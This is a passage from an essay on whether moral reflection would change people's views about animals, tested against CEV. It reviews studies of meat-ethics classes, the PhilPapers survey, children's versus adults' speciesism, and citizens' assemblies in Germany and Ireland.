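The meal figures come from 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for purchases of at least $4.99 by 495 of the students. Receipts are much better evidence than asking students what they ate. The drop from 52% to 45% means the students gave up about one meat meal in seven. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, meat eating showed no sign of going back up in the two months of data. A separate test, in which students received $10 restaurant vouchers, found no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

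In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and colleagues had 730 students in three large classes read and discuss the same article, and showed half of them a video. Faunalytics' summary, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, reports that the students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and bought less meat.

These changes are real, but they came from a single class that was not neutral. The students were assigned no reading in defence of eating meat, although the teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion. The assistants had chosen which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat groups were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it is unclear which part of the teaching changed what students bought. It could have been the argument, the footage, or a wish to please a likeable teacher, and only the argument looks much like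 the reflection that CEV involves.

The researchers also chose meat partly because students' opinions about it were likely to be unstable, and because most philosophers who write on the subject agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. The result therefore can't show that reflection brings people together on questions where experts disagree. Most of the students also remained unconvinced. Fourteen extra people in a hundred would be more than the seven needed when the hundred-person example adds up gains and losses, but only if each came to care as much as the original ten, and giving up one meat meal in seven doesn't show that.

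Little earlier research supports the broader claim that teaching ethics changes behaviour. Schwitzgebel reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013). He found no overall effect but judged the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

### What philosophers think

Philosophers have reflected on moral questions more than most people, so their views might indicate where longer reflection leads. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned 1,785 philosophers. About 48% thought it was permissible to eat meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances. About 45% thought it was wrong to eat meat, including 18% who thought it was wrong to eat any animal products.

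Philosophers seem to be much more critical of eating meat than the public. Only about 3% of people in the US are vegetarian or vegan, though diet is an imperfect measure of moral opinion. But even after careers spent thinking about arguments, philosophers are split almost evenly on eating meat. They also disagree about which beings are conscious, one of the facts that extrapolation is supposed to settle. About two thirds thought that fish are conscious, about a third thought that flies are, and about 39% thought that some future AI systems would be.

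The survey can't show that reflection changed anyone's view. People who already worry about animals may be more likely to study philosophy. More than half of the teaching assistants in the Riverside study were vegetarians, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues say reflects a high rate among American philosophy PhD students. Tomasik noticed a similar problem with LessWrong, a forum devoted to careful reasoning. In a 2012 survey, 12.4% of its users were vegetarian, but he thought that rate was probably typical of elite universities.

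It is also discouraging that philosophers report eating meat about as often as other professors, even though they are much more likely to say that it is wrong. If their extrapolated selves resembled them, an AI would have to decide whether to follow their stated views or their behavior.

### Children and adults

Children's choices could show what people value before society has taught them how to treat animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 622 people, including children aged five to nine, whom to save in dilemmas with different numbers of humans, dogs and pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. The children often chose to save several dogs over one human, and most chose to save ten pigs over one human.

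A second study suggests the same conclusion. *The Development of Speciesism* (McGuire, Palmer and Faber, 2022) compared 479 people in three age groups. Compared with the adults, the children, who were nine to eleven, thought that farm animals deserved better treatment and found eating animals less acceptable.

These results support two opposite predictions. If adults favour humans because their culture taught them to and because they need to feel comfortable about eating meat, then reflection that removed those influences might bring back some of the children's concern. If adults favour humans because they understand more about what a human life contains, then growing up is a form of extrapolation that narrows concern for animals. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations. The children were also judging imaginary emergencies, and they know much less than adults about farms,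 money and what animals can feel.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public to hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. This is closer to reflecting together than a class is, because the members aren't students and nobody grades them.

In 2023 the German parliament set up an assembly of 160 people on food policy. Its recommendations, published in early 2024, included a compulsory animal welfare label and a consumer levy to pay for better treatment of farmed animals. Consumers would have to pay something for animals, whereas most surveys don't require respondents to pay. The assembly did not propose ending animal farming, so tens of millions of animals would remain on farms. Its recommendations resemble the reform option in the three-way vote described earlier.

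In its 2023 report, Ireland's assembly on biodiversity, made up of 99 members of the public and a chair, recommended a referendum on protecting nature in the constitution, including rights for nature itself. The recommendation extends concern beyond humans, but more to species and habitats than to individual animals. For example, a constitution that protected a woodland might require people to kill the deer that strip its young trees.

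Assemblies are still a weak guide to what the whole public would want on reflection. Many invitees decline, so those who attend may be unusually interested in the subject. The organisers choose the question and the experts, and the members meet for only a few weekends. Their recommendations also don't show how many members changed their minds, because some may have wanted better conditions for animals before they arrived.
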